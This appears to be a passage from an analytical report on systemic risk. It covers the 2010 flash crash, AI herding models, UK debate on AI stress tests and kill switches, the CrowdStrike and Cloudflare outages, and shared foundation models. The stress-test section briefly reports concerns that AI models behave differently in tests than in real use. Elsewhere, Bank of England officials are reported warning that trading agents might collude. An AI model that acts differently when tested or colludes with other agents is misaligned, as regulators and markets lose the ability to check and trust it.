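Trading programs can harm a market when many of them take protective action at the same moment, much as the Virginia data centres disturbed the grid. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by several percent within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. The programs involved followed simple rules, unlike modern AI, but one program's sales triggered another's, and that can happen with sophisticated programs too.

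The US regulators for futures and shares, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash. Their staffs released their findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010).

### From futures to single shares

Slides from the SEC (2010) show that the market was already falling that afternoon. At 2:32 p.m., a fund manager began using a program to sell about $4.1 billion of E-minis, futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Each minute, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "regardless of price or time", according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. This rule is reasonable on an ordinary day, because a busy market usually has plenty of buyers.

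High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, absorbed the selling for nine minutes. Over the next three minutes they sold aggressively, which added to the volume and made the fund manager's program sell faster. They then passed contracts back and forth among themselves for another minute and a half because too few long-term buyers wanted them, and those trades also counted as volume.

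By 2:45, the fund manager had sold about 35,000 contracts, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. "Fundamental" sellers as a group, meaning those who weren't planning to buy back within minutes, had sold about 80,000. Fundamental buyers had bought about 50,000, leaving a gap of about 30,000 contracts, slightly less than the fund manager alone had sold. Even without that order, the gap might have remained, since some of the buyers probably bought only because prices had dropped.

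Traders who compare prices across the two markets spread the fall to shares. When E-minis became cheaper than the shares behind the index, they bought E-minis and sold either the shares or SPY, a fund that holds them. By 2:45:28, standing orders to buy SPY had shrunk to about 600,000 shares, a quarter of their level that morning.

At that moment, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) automatically paused E-mini trading for five seconds. The exchange's software does this when stop-loss orders, which investors leave to sell once the price drops to a chosen level, would push the price below a permitted range (IFM, 2011). During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades went through.

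The E-mini had just reached its low for the day. After the pause it began to recover, and SPY followed. CME Group (2010) credits the pause with letting traders supply the missing orders. CME has an interest in praising its own software, but the SEC's slides also date the rebound to the pause. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51 while the market rose, so its sales alone could not push prices down once buyers had returned.

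The pause did not protect individual shares, which had their own shortage of buyers from about 2:45. Many trading firms had programs that stopped automatically after a sharp price move so that staff could check for errors. When enough of them stopped at once, the only bids left for some shares were placeholders far below any realistic price, and some shares sold for a penny. A validator would probably have approved each firm's stop, which was a sensible precaution on its own.

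### The dispute over causes

FOW's headline gives the simplest reading of the official report, that a big trade on a bad day caused the crash. One firm, quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*, argued that its trades could not have been disruptive because the E-mini rose while it was trading. This is weak evidence, since the fund manager's program also sold while the market was rising. The regulators' preliminary report had already pointed to a second problem, the withdrawal of many active traders between 2:30 and 2:45.

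*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) compared trading on 6 May 2010 with the previous three days, using records of individual E-mini trades. It found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. These firms normally hold few contracts and resell them quickly. This does little harm when long-term buyers are waiting, but on 6 May it meant that the same contracts were traded repeatedly.

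US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty. His orders may have made the market more fragile, but they don't explain why it recovered after a five-second pause. The size of the fall seems to have depended more on how traders reacted to each other than on any one order.

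### How feedback multiplies a fall

Suppose some bad news lowers prices by d percent. The fall triggers sales, which lower prices by a further g times d. That second fall triggers more sales, which lower prices by g²d, and so on. If g is below 1, the total fall is

d + gd + g²d + g³d + … = d/(1 − g)

The number g is called the feedback gain. An initial 1% fall grows to 2% in total when g is 0.5, and to 10% when g is 0.9. If g reaches 1, the fall continues until something changes, such as new buyers arriving or an exchange halting trading.

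The fund manager's program sold in proportion to trading volume, at 9%, so its own sales could raise the volume and cause it to sell more. Suppose other traders' ordinary business produces a volume of V contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands k times within that minute, counting the first sale. The program's sales then settle at 0.09V/(1 − 0.09k) a minute. If every contract goes straight to a lasting owner (k = 1), that is about 10% of V. If each changes hands ten times, it is 90% of V, and if each changes hands twelve times, the sales keep growing. The real market was more complicated, but the formula shows how a rule that looks modest can lead to runaway selling when fast traders resell to each other.

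For the market as a whole, g is the amount that traders sell after a 1% fall, multiplied by how far each sale moves the price. Similar models increase the amount sold because more firms sell at once and fewer buy.

Leverage, which means investing with borrowed money, also increases how much a fund sells after prices fall, if the fund keeps its leverage constant. Suppose a fund owns £100 of shares and borrowed £80 to buy them, so its assets are five times its own £20. After a 1% fall, it has £99 of shares and £19 of its own money. To return to a ratio of five, it has to sell £4 of shares, leaving £95. In general, a fund that keeps its leverage at L sells (L − 1)% of its original assets after a 1% fall.

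The second part is larger in thin markets, because each sale moves the price further when there are fewer buyers. The next table applies this to a hypothetical group of funds with £20 billion of shares.

| Leverage and behaviour | Sales after a 1% fall | Price fall per £1 billion sold | g | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, half the funds sell | £0.4 billion | 0.5% | 0.2 | 1.25% |
| 5, all sell | £0.8 billion | 0.5% | 0.4 | 1.7% |
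| 5, all sell in a thin market | £0.8 billion | 1% | 0.8 | 5% |
| 10, all sell | £1.8 billion | 0.5% | 0.9 | 10% |

In the crash, orders to buy SPY fell to a quarter of their morning level. If price impact is inversely proportional to buy orders, that drop alone multiplies the gain, g, by four. A market with a low g of 0.2 in the morning could have had a g of 0.8 by the afternoon, so a gain measured on a calm day is a poor estimate of the gain on a bad day.

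In July 2026 the Bank of England warned that the same conditions (concentration, similar bets on recent trends and increased leverage) could amplify a fall in share prices, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes a recent case that did not involve AI, in which hedge funds reducing their leverage apparently helped push up French government borrowing costs. The effect on other markets was limited, so the shock was probably not amplified much as it spread between them.

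### Why Knight Capital's error did not spread

In August 2012, a faulty software release at Knight Capital, a large US share-trading firm, flooded the market with unintended orders. Staff had failed to install the new code on one server, where old code began trading. The losses nearly destroyed Knight, and outside investors had to rescue it.

This was a worse software fault than anything in the flash crash, where most programs worked as designed. But only Knight ran the faulty code, so other firms had no reason to send the same mistaken orders. When Knight's orders pushed a share to an odd price, many firms could profit by trading against them, which pushed the price back. In the formula, d was large for some shares but g was small.

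Knight's losses were also mostly other traders' gains, and its owners and rescuers covered the losses. If Knight had failed to pay for its trades, the damage could have spread to the firms it traded with. A firm can prevent most errors like Knight's by rolling out changes in stages and keeping a switch to stop its own trading. Neither measure would have helped much on 6 May 2010, when many firms stopped trading.

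### A model of AI and systemic risk

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, an April preprint, apply similar arithmetic to AI. Their multiplier is 1/(1 − r), where

r = φρβ/λ′

Here φ is the share of investors who use AI, ρ measures how similar their models' errors are, β is how strongly a wrong price changes the real value of the asset, and λ′ is how far trades move the price. A wrong price can affect real value if, for example, a company whose shares have dropped has to pay more to borrow. AI models then learn from the lower price, and their next predictions are more pessimistic.

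If β is zero, the multiplier is 1, so similar models would still make prices more volatile but would not set off a feedback loop. Meng and Chen also argue that the trend could be hard to reverse, because analysts who rely on AI lose the skills they would need to work without it.

Meng and Chen set φ at 0.70, ρ at 0.60 and β at 0.28, and get a multiplier between 1.18 and 1.54. A crash that would have cost investors 10% would then cost them about 12% to 15%. This is serious but far below the tenfold amplification in the invented example.

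Meng and Chen mainly use the quarterly holdings that large US investment managers report to the SEC. The average similarity between two managers' portfolios rose from 0.089 in 2013–2016 to 0.100 in 2016–2022, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. In two quarters of 2020, during the Covid crisis, it rose as high as 0.131. AI may explain part of the rise, but so may the growth of a few huge technology companies that almost everyone owns. Meng and Chen run several checks for such alternative explanations and call their evidence on causes suggestive.

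These estimates are less certain than the range suggests. Meng and Chen infer φ from the trend towards similar portfolios, the same trend they want AI to explain. They acknowledge that their estimate of β may include investors who are only learning from prices. The three values multiply to about 0.12, so r reaches 0.15 to 0.35 only if λ′ is between about 0.8 and 0.3. The holdings data are quarterly, so they cannot show what happens within minutes. The paper's table of crashes from 2010 to 2024 contains intraday figures that the model generated.

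Meng and Chen's formula also seems to conflict with the simple loop, in which thin markets are dangerous because each sale moves the price further. In the formula, r rises when the price impact, λ′, falls. They describe a falling λ′ as a loss of market depth, but their list of symbols defines λ as the inverse of depth. Until somebody resolves this, the paper is better used as an argument that several risks multiply each other than as a forecast of how much worse the next crash will be.

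### Do language models herd?

*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve study, tested part of the theory by repeating classic laboratory experiments on herding with language models in place of people. The models relied mostly on their private information and followed the crowd less than humans had. Explicit instructions to maximise profit could make them herd when herding was profitable.

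This is reassuring about imitation, but similar models can sell together without imitating each other. In a real market, a hundred firms may give the same news story to the same language model, and each may independently conclude that it should sell. This kind of experiment would not detect that, because it gives each trader a separate private hint about what an asset is worth.

Suppose 100 traders each make errors of a typical size of 1. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, and the average error is about 0.1. With Meng and Chen's ρ of 0.6, the average error is about 0.6, and adding more traders barely reduces it. This can happen even if no trader watches the others.

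Project Logos may give better evidence. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2026), which serves central banks, is working with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank to build a simulated market with language models as portfolio managers. The researchers plan to compare the models with rule-based traders, look for what makes their behaviour correlated, see whether they amplify stress, and try ways to change that. The planned result is a proof of concept, so it may show that a danger exists without showing how large it is in a real market.

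### Why each firm's validator misses the risk

A validator at an investment firm usually tests a trading model on past prices. Those prices reflect what other firms did at the time, so the test cannot show how rivals will react now that many of them use similar models.

Suppose the £1.8 billion of sales in the last row of the table comes from ten firms, each selling £180 million after a 1% fall. A firm that tests only its own model would find that its sales lower the price by another 0.09%, so its own g is 0.09 and it would amplify a 1% fall to about 1.1%, which looks harmless. Validators at all ten firms could correctly report this result, even though the firms together have a g of 0.9 and would turn a 1% fall into a total fall of 10%.

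A firm can't find the second figure by testing harder, because it doesn't know its rivals' models, positions or borrowing, which they have every reason to keep secret. The US guidance on aggregate risk, SR 26-2, covers the models inside one bank. The model may also have no fault, since selling early in a falling market can be the right decision for each firm. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for risks to the whole system, says in *Financial Stability in Focus* that risks can arise from firms' collective behaviour even when supervisors have each firm's own risks under control.

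Somebody with access to many firms therefore has to do the test. That is the argument for AI stress tests.

### The UK debate over AI stress tests

In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) to run AI-specific stress tests and abandon a "wait and see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Britain Needs ‘AI Stress Tests’ for Financial Services, Lawmakers Say* (2026).

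The Bank's deputy governor replied on 1 April in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026). She rejected the description "wait and see" and agreed that stress tests were valuable, but did not promise a separate one for AI. The Bank would instead use AI scenarios to inform its wider stress testing, add them to cyber and operational tests, and study herding through simulation.

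The Bank's tone has since grown more urgent. In June, Breeden called for central banks to adapt fast (*Agents of change*, 2026). The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* quotes her as saying that agents could amplify volatility if they respond alike to the same prompts. In November, FPC member Jonathan Hall added that trading agents might collude and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

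The Bank of England's system-wide exercises examine how banks, funds and insurers affect each other. The current exercise covers private markets and is due to finish in 2027. AI was among the options for the next one, according to unnamed sources in Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026), but the Bank had not made a decision by October.

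The current exercise already includes a fall in the value of AI companies, which tests whether the financial system can survive losses on AI investments. It would not show whether firms' trading models would all sell at the same time, so a regulator could truthfully say it had run an AI stress test without examining this risk.

A regulator could instead test behaviour by sending the same invented trading day to 20 firms and asking each to run its models on it without trading. It would add up the orders, estimate how they would move prices, send the new prices back, and repeat. Suppose the invented day begins with a 1% fall and the firms respond by selling a net £600 million. If £1 billion of sales lowers the price by 0.5%, the firms' sales would lower it by a further 0.3%, giving a g of 0.3 for the first round. Firms already run trading models on past data, so the test would take less work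 than validating each model again.

The hard part is estimating g accurately. If the regulator's estimate is 0.8 but the true value could be from 0.7 to 0.9, a 1% shock could become a fall of between 3.3% and 10%. Price impact is especially uncertain because buyers withdraw in a crisis. Firms also update their models, trade from other countries and may be outside the regulator's supervision. Breeden notes that some AI models behave differently in tests than in real use. If firms adjusted their models to do well on the regulator's scenario, the test might make the models more alike. A regulator could reduce this risk by changing the scenario each time and keeping it secret beforehand.

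Even a rough test would be useful for comparison. It could show that ten firms' models sell on the same signal, or that g doubles when one group of funds has to repay loans. The regulator could then ask those firms to hold more capital or borrow less. Sound practice inside each firm is a poor substitute for such a test. The Bank has contributed to 12 practices for responsible AI adoption from the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial authorities from the G20 countries. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) says they cover areas such as management oversight, model governance, testing and incident management. A firm can do all of these without finding out what its rivals' models would do.

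### Trading halts and kill switches

Trading halts work even when nobody has measured the gain, g. With a gain of 0.9, a 1% fall grows to about 6.5% after ten rounds of selling, counting the first fall as round one. A halt that brings buyers back at that point prevents the remaining 3.5%. With a gain of 0.5, the total fall is only 2% and almost all of it has happened by then, so a halt would prevent very little. If each round takes a second, people will be too slow to decide on a halt, which is why CME's pause was automatic.

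The pause worked in 2010 because buyers existed and only needed time to return. An advisory committee set up after the crash thought five seconds might not be enough after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Five seconds could also be too short when similar AI models are trading. If the models are all still selling after the pause, people have to step in as buyers, and people need minutes to decide whether a price makes sense.

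Pausing trading in one market can also move the selling to another, so markets need to coordinate their halts. In Meng and Chen's simulation, limits on trading speed made crashes worse because fast AI traders withdrew and slower ones could not replace them.

Breeden has raised the possibility of market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. A circuit breaker temporarily stops all trading, but a kill switch that disables only AI traders leaves the market open without them. If those traders were supplying most of the bids, switching them off could repeat what happened to individual shares in 2010. A regulator would need to know how much of the buying comes from AI before using such a switch.

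For now, few firms give AI that much independence. In a survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October 2026, 80% of respondents to the full questionnaire used agents to support decisions that people controlled, according to Business Quarter. The survey also found that 46% had agents that could act within set limits, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Firms could fall into more than one group. These figures cover all uses, so the share of firms letting agents trade on their own is probably smaller. The FPC considers agents' current role in the most important financial functions limited, but wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority.

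## Faulty updates at CrowdStrike and Cloudflare

Knight Capital's faulty release in 2012 mostly hurt Knight, because no other firm ran the code. CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, sends the same updates to customers in many industries. On 19 July 2024, one update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). On 18 November 2025, Cloudflare, which delivers web pages and blocks attacks for other companies' websites, sent out an oversized data file that stopped most of its traffic. In both cases, the company sent out a small file with fewer safeguards than it used for new software. Neither outage began with a wrong prediction by an AI model.

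### A missing 21st input

CrowdStrike's Falcon product installs a program called a sensor on each computer to watch for attacks. New versions of the sensor include new code and AI models. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out small files of detection rules to respond quickly to new threats. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that these rules are separate from the AI models.

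Each rule fills in a template in the sensor's code. In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a template for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The template's definition listed 21 inputs, but the sensor supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every rule had a wildcard, which matches anything, in the 21st field. The sensor therefore never read the missing input.

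CrowdStrike released the faulty update at 04:09 UTC on 19 July, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The update contained two new rules, one of which looked for a specific value in the 21st field. When the sensor tried to check that field, it read past the end of its list of inputs into invalid memory. An ordinary program usually just closes after such an error, but part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, so the whole computer crashed.

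### Why the tests missed it

CrowdStrike had run 12 automated test cases on the template, all with a wildcard in the 21st field. A stress test also used a rule that matched any value. Several rules, again with wildcards, then worked on customers' computers for months. The rule of three applies only to trials that could have revealed the fault, and none of these could, so the months without a failure were not evidence that the template was safe. More tests with a wildcard in the 21st field would have missed the fault too.

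The last check was the Content Validator, a program that compared each new file with the template's definition. The definition listed 21 inputs, so a rule that used all 21 passed. The program did not load the file into the part of the sensor that would read it. Validation is supposed to be independent, but this check relied on the developers' definition and so could not detect the error in it.

CrowdStrike also puts each new sensor version through Microsoft's certification tests for Windows. Those tests use the rule files current at the time, so they could not cover a rule CrowdStrike wrote later. An FDA clearance has the same limit when a company keeps changing its device afterward.

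### How the crashes reached patients

The 8.5 million computers were less than 1% of all Windows machines, but Microsoft says the effects were broad because CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services. The outage shut down flights, banks and some hospital operations, according to Healthcare Brew (2026). At Mass General Brigham, the health system from the sepsis study, 45,000 computers crashed and staff had to keep records on paper. Fortune (2024) reported that its Brigham and Women's Hospital cancelled all non-urgent surgeries, procedures and visits. Cone Health in North Carolina also cancelled treatments and surgeries. Emergency rooms mostly stayed open.

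This was mainly a common-mode failure. Computers at hospitals and banks crashed because they all ran the same sensor, not because failures at the banks spread to the hospitals. Many applications may one day similarly share one supplier's AI model.

The crashes caused problems beyond the computers that failed. Labcorp, which runs tests for doctors and hospitals, had trouble delivering results, so a patient could wait longer for treatment even in a hospital whose own computers worked. Some local emergency call centres went down, which also affected hospitals, according to the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals*. The association stressed that the impact varied widely and that some hospitals noticed little or nothing. At airlines, disruption can continue after the computers are working again because planes and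 crews may still be in the wrong cities.

### Measuring the effect on hospitals

In a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, Tully and colleagues at the University of California San Diego tried to count the affected hospitals. They probed hospitals' internet-facing systems before, during and after the outage, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*. They counted a system as disrupted if it stopped responding on 19 July. The study covered 2,232 hospitals that used Epic's records software and had at least one public connection point for exchanging patient data.

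They detected disruptions at 759 of these hospitals, or 34%, as Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* (2025) reports. The disruptions affected 1,098 services. Of these, 239 directly concerned patients, such as systems for viewing scans or records; 169 supported hospital operations, such as staff scheduling; and 58 supported research. The other 632 were impossible to classify or irrelevant to the hospital's ongoing work, such as test versions of software. Many services recovered within six hours, but 43 were down for more than 48 hours.

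CrowdStrike called the study "junk science" and objected that the researchers had not checked with the hospitals whether the systems ran Windows and CrowdStrike's software, or whether a failed response meant an outage. These are fair questions. A system can stop responding because of maintenance or a network fault, and the researchers acknowledged that there could be other explanations.

However, such background failures are unlikely to explain most of the total. If 5% of hospitals had a failure on an ordinary day, about 112 of the 2,232 would have shown one anyway, leaving about 650. The 5% is a guess, but the true figure would have to be several times higher for the update's effect to be small.

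The study could also have missed hospitals, because its scans could not easily detect cloud services or anything behind a firewall, where ward computers usually are. The count of 759 is therefore a rough estimate of how many hospitals had a visible disruption, and it does not measure harm to patients. CrowdStrike could probably produce a better count, since it knows which customers run its sensor and tracks how many sensors are online.

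### How a data file stopped Cloudflare's network

Every request to a Cloudflare customer's website passes through a proxy, software that checks the request and forwards it. One part of the proxy uses a machine learning model to estimate whether a request comes from a person or a bot. The model needs a "feature file", which lists the traits it uses. A database query generated a new file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent it to its entire network so that the model could keep up with new bots (Cloudflare, 2025).

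At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, Cloudflare changed the permissions on that database. The query listed columns without specifying which part of the database to search, because until then only one part had been visible. After the change, it also returned columns from a second part, so the file contained many duplicate features.

The proxy had reserved memory for at most 200 features. The model normally used about 60, but the new file contained more than 200. Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, which would mean only about 120 features, and does not explain the difference. The proxy's code did not handle files over the limit, so it stopped with an error instead of going back to the previous file. Visitors to customers' websites saw error pages. ThousandEyes (2025), which monitors internet services, found that a significant share of the Cloudflare-dependent services it tracked were failing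 within minutes.

An older version of the proxy kept forwarding requests but gave each one a bot score of zero, so customers who used the score to block bots would have blocked many real visitors. Monitoring that looked only for crashes would have missed this failure.

The failure also spread to other Cloudflare products that depended on the proxy, including its data store, its login service for companies' internal applications, and Turnstile, which checks that a visitor is human. Cloudflare used Turnstile on the login page of its own dashboard, so most customers could not log in to change their settings during the outage.

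An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, three minutes after the first errors in Cloudflare's timeline, but engineers were not confident that the file was the cause until 13:37. Cloudflare was changing the database gradually, so at first only part of it produced bad files. Every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, so it kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs outside its network, went down at the same time by coincidence, which made an attack seem more likely.

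Changing the database gradually offered little protection, because each bad file still went to every server at once. It also made the cause harder to find. To limit the effects of a change, a company has to deploy in stages everything the change produces, including data files not usually considered releases.

### Why an accuracy test would have missed the fault

A validator would test the bot detector's accuracy by giving it past requests already labelled as human or automated and comparing its scores with the labels. But the proxy failed while loading the file, before the model could score anything. The model hadn't become worse at recognising bots, which is what this test measures.

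If the validator's test computer had reserved more memory than the live proxy, the oversized file might have loaded and the model's accuracy might have looked normal. A test with the same memory limit would have revealed the failure, but only if somebody had run it on that morning's file. Cloudflare generated a file every five minutes, or 288 a day, and a validator cannot repeat a full accuracy test that often.

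A much simpler check would have caught the fault. Software could count the features in each file and reject any file with more than 200. It could also load the file on one server and test it with some requests before releasing the file to the other servers. Banks and hospitals need checks like these too, because a credit model that does well on a clean set of past loans can fail when a supplier changes the format of the live data.

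### The two outages compared

| | CrowdStrike, July 2024 | Cloudflare, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What the company tested | The template, with wildcards in the 21st field, and the new file against the template's definition | New software versions, in stages, but not how the proxy would handle an oversized file |
| What it assumed | The sensor would supply 21 inputs | The query would search one part of the database and return fewer than 200 features |
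| How the file spread | To customers' computers without a staged rollout | To the whole network within minutes |
| How staff traced the fault | Crash records showed the sensor reading invalid memory | An alarm came within three minutes, but identifying the file took about two hours |
| Recovery | About 99% of sensors back online within 11 days | Most traffic back in about three hours, everything in under six |
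| Why it took that long | Staff had to repair many computers by hand | Engineers suspected an attack and could not reach some of their tools |

CrowdStrike does not say how it first learned of the crashes. Cloudflare later said its main failure lasted about two hours and ten minutes, which is shorter than the three hours in its timeline.

Cloudflare recovered faster mainly because it runs its own servers, so engineers could replace the file centrally once they knew the cause. CrowdStrike's sensor loads early when a computer starts, so a restarted computer could crash again before it received a correction. If each repair takes a technician 15 minutes, repairing Mass General Brigham's 45,000 computers would take about 11,000 hours of work.

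Both faults also slowed their own repair. A crashed computer could not reliably download the fix, and Cloudflare found that its own security systems kept some staff from the tools they needed. After Cloudflare restored the correct file, a backlog of login attempts overwhelmed its dashboard for most of an hour. Communications failures had similarly slowed the recovery from Italy's blackout.

### What a first stage of 1% would have saved

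If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of the affected computers first and stopped when they crashed, it would have exposed 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. At 15 minutes per machine, repairs would have taken about 21,000 hours instead of 2.1 million.

The harm from a faulty first stage depends on which computers make up the 1%. If CrowdStrike had picked whole organisations, two health systems the size of Mass General Brigham would have filled that stage, and both might have had to cancel surgery. If it had picked 1% of computers at random, about 450 of Mass General Brigham's would have crashed, and staff could have worked around that more easily.

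A first stage also has to reveal the fault. Let f be the share of computers in it and m the chance that nobody notices the fault before the update goes to everyone else. The expected share of computers exposed is then

f + m(1 − f)

| First stage (f) | Chance of missing the fault (m) | Expected number of computers exposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.5 million |
| 1% | 0% | 85,000 |
| 1% | 5% | 506,000 |
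| 0.5% | 5% | 465,000 |
| 1% | 2.5% | 295,000 |

If the first stage has a 5% chance of missing the fault, halving that chance helps much more than halving the number of computers in the stage. A company should therefore put more effort into watching the first computers closely than into minimizing their number.

The new file made sensors crash soon after they received it, so CrowdStrike staff would probably have seen the problem before any customer did if they had loaded the file on just one ordinary Windows machine. Staged rollout is most valuable for faults that appear only on certain machines or in combination with certain other software, which a small test laboratory may not have.

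### What it costs to wait

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare sent these files quickly because attackers move quickly. If a detection rule spends two hours in the early stages of a rollout, most customers go without it for that time. Cloudflare could send a configuration change to 90% of its servers within seconds and considered that speed a feature.

Suppose a company gives each new rule file to 1% of customers for an hour, then to 10% for another hour, and then to everyone. In the first hour 99% of customers are waiting, and in the second hour 90% are, so the average delay is 1.89 hours. If one file in 10,000 would crash all 8.5 million computers, and the company always detects the fault in the first stage, the staged rollout prevents an average of about 840 crashes per file.

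If a break-in does ten times as much harm as a crash, the delay does more harm than it prevents only when the new rule would stop more than about 45 break-ins an hour. Shortening each stage to five minutes raises that threshold to more than 500, and a fault like CrowdStrike's would probably still show up in time. These numbers are invented, and if only one file in 100,000 were catastrophic, the thresholds would be a tenth as high. But they suggest that most updates can wait a little, and that a company facing a very fast attack should try shortening the stages before it skips them.

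Cloudflare's outage on 5 December 2025 shows that companies don't always reserve their fastest release system for their most urgent changes. Cloudflare explains that it was gradually releasing an urgent change to protect customers from a serious vulnerability in React, a popular tool for building websites. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal testing tool did not support the change, so they turned the tool off. They made this much less urgent change through a system that had no gradual rollout, and it took down 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cloudflare's latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* calls this second change "seemingly innocent".

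Cloudflare had released new software to employees first, then to growing shares of customers, and its system could automatically reverse a bad release. Configuration changes skipped these safeguards. After the second outage, Cloudflare concluded that changes rarely need to take effect almost instantly, although it is often useful when they do.

### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check the length of its list before reading from it. It also added tests with a specific value in every field and began testing every new rule instead of relying on the first test of each template. New rules now go to a small group first and then to progressively larger ones, with a waiting period after each step. Customers can choose when and where to install them. CrowdStrike also hired two outside companies to review the sensor's code.

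The length check is probably the most useful of these measures, because it does not require anyone to predict which rule will cause trouble. It should let a rule that refers to a missing input fail without crashing the computer. The staged rollout guards against kinds of faults that CrowdStrike has not thought of.

A clean record would be weak evidence that the changes worked. If CrowdStrike had a disaster like this once every ten years on average, it would have an 82% chance of avoiding one for the next two years even if it changed nothing. Customers can learn more by asking how the stages work and how often CrowdStrike has stopped a rule at the first stage.

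### Cloudflare's programme and the outages since

Cloudflare announced a programme called "Code Orange: Fail Small" in December 2025. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) reported on 1 May that the programme was finished. The company now releases most configuration changes gradually, watches for errors and reverses bad changes automatically. If a server cannot read a new feature file, it keeps using the old one. If it has no old file, it lets traffic through, because Cloudflare would rather admit some bots than shut out everyone.

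Cloudflare also created emergency access to 18 key services and practised using it with more than 200 staff. Its engineers must now follow written rules, which AI code reviewers help to enforce. The reviewers can miss violations, so Cloudflare still has to check how well they work.

Cloudflare sends changes to free customers first for at least one of its systems. This protects the customers whose services are most critical, but free customers may use simpler settings, so this stage could miss a fault that appears only in a large bank's complicated set-up.

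In February 2026, a change made as part of the programme caused an outage. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, and the company wanted to automate the risky manual process for removing them. But the new software left a value blank when it requested the blocks due for removal, so the database returned every block and the software began deleting them all.

Tuber and Trumic (2026) explain in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* that engineers had tested the steps a customer would take but had not fully tested the software acting on its own. Their test data was also too unlike the real data to reveal the fault. CrowdStrike had made a similar mistake by testing the uses it expected but not the one that caused the crash.

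The software withdrew about 1,100 of the 4,306 blocks, or 25%, in 50 minutes before an engineer stopped it. Withdrawing them all at that rate would have taken about three and a quarter hours. Working through the list gradually limited the damage, but this was not a proper staged rollout, because nothing made the software pause and check for errors. A first stage of 1% would have stopped after 43 blocks. Restoring everything took until 23:03, about five hours after the first withdrawals, though Tuber and Trumic give the total as six hours and seven minutes. Customers had lost different combinations of settings, so engineers could not repair every customer's settings in the same way.

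This outage shows that work on safety can introduce new faults, as Littlewood and Strigini warned about software fixes. It does not show that the completed safeguards failed, because Cloudflare had not yet finished the programme. Tuber and Trumic wrote that Cloudflare would add an automatic stop for deletions that are too fast or too broad.

The evidence since May is limited. On 18 November 2026, Cloudflare had network trouble in seven Indian cities, according to outages.live's *Network disruption across multiple colocations in India* (2026). Eight days later, its dashboard and some of its APIs had a partial outage, but cached web pages and security features at the edge of its network kept working (outages.live, *Cloudflare Dashboard and Cloudflare API service issues*, 2026). Both incidents were more contained than the one in November 2025, but the notices don't state their causes, so the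 new safeguards may not be the reason. Cloudflare could provide better evidence by publishing how many bad changes its system has reversed and how many customers each one reached before it was reversed.

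## Foundation models shared across sectors

CrowdStrike and Cloudflare each disrupted customers in many industries with a single file. A foundation model supplier could do the same with a single new version. The tools that draft a hospital's notes and a bank's credit memos may send their requests to the same model, even if the hospital and the bank bought them from different vendors.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in the *International AI Safety Report* that a small number of models, mostly from the US and China, underpin applications in healthcare, finance and other fields, which creates single points of failure. Cost is probably one reason there are so few. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027 if recent growth continues. Foundation models accounted for about a sixth of AI uses in a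 survey of UK financial firms published in November 2024, according to Shelby's *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026).

### Who can test what

A chip maker sells processors to a cloud company, which rents computing time to a model developer. The developer trains the model and charges software vendors to use it. A vendor adds instructions, document search and a user interface, then sells the product to a hospital or bank. Some companies do more than one of these jobs.

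| Company | What it can test | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker or cloud company | Whether the computers work and how fast they recover from a fault | Whether the model's answers are right |
| Model developer | The model's general abilities and known weaknesses | Many of the uses that customers will find for it |
| Software vendor | The whole product, on sample documents | The model's training data and most of each customer's records |
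| Hospital or bank | The product with its own cases and staff | What has changed inside the model and who else relies on it |

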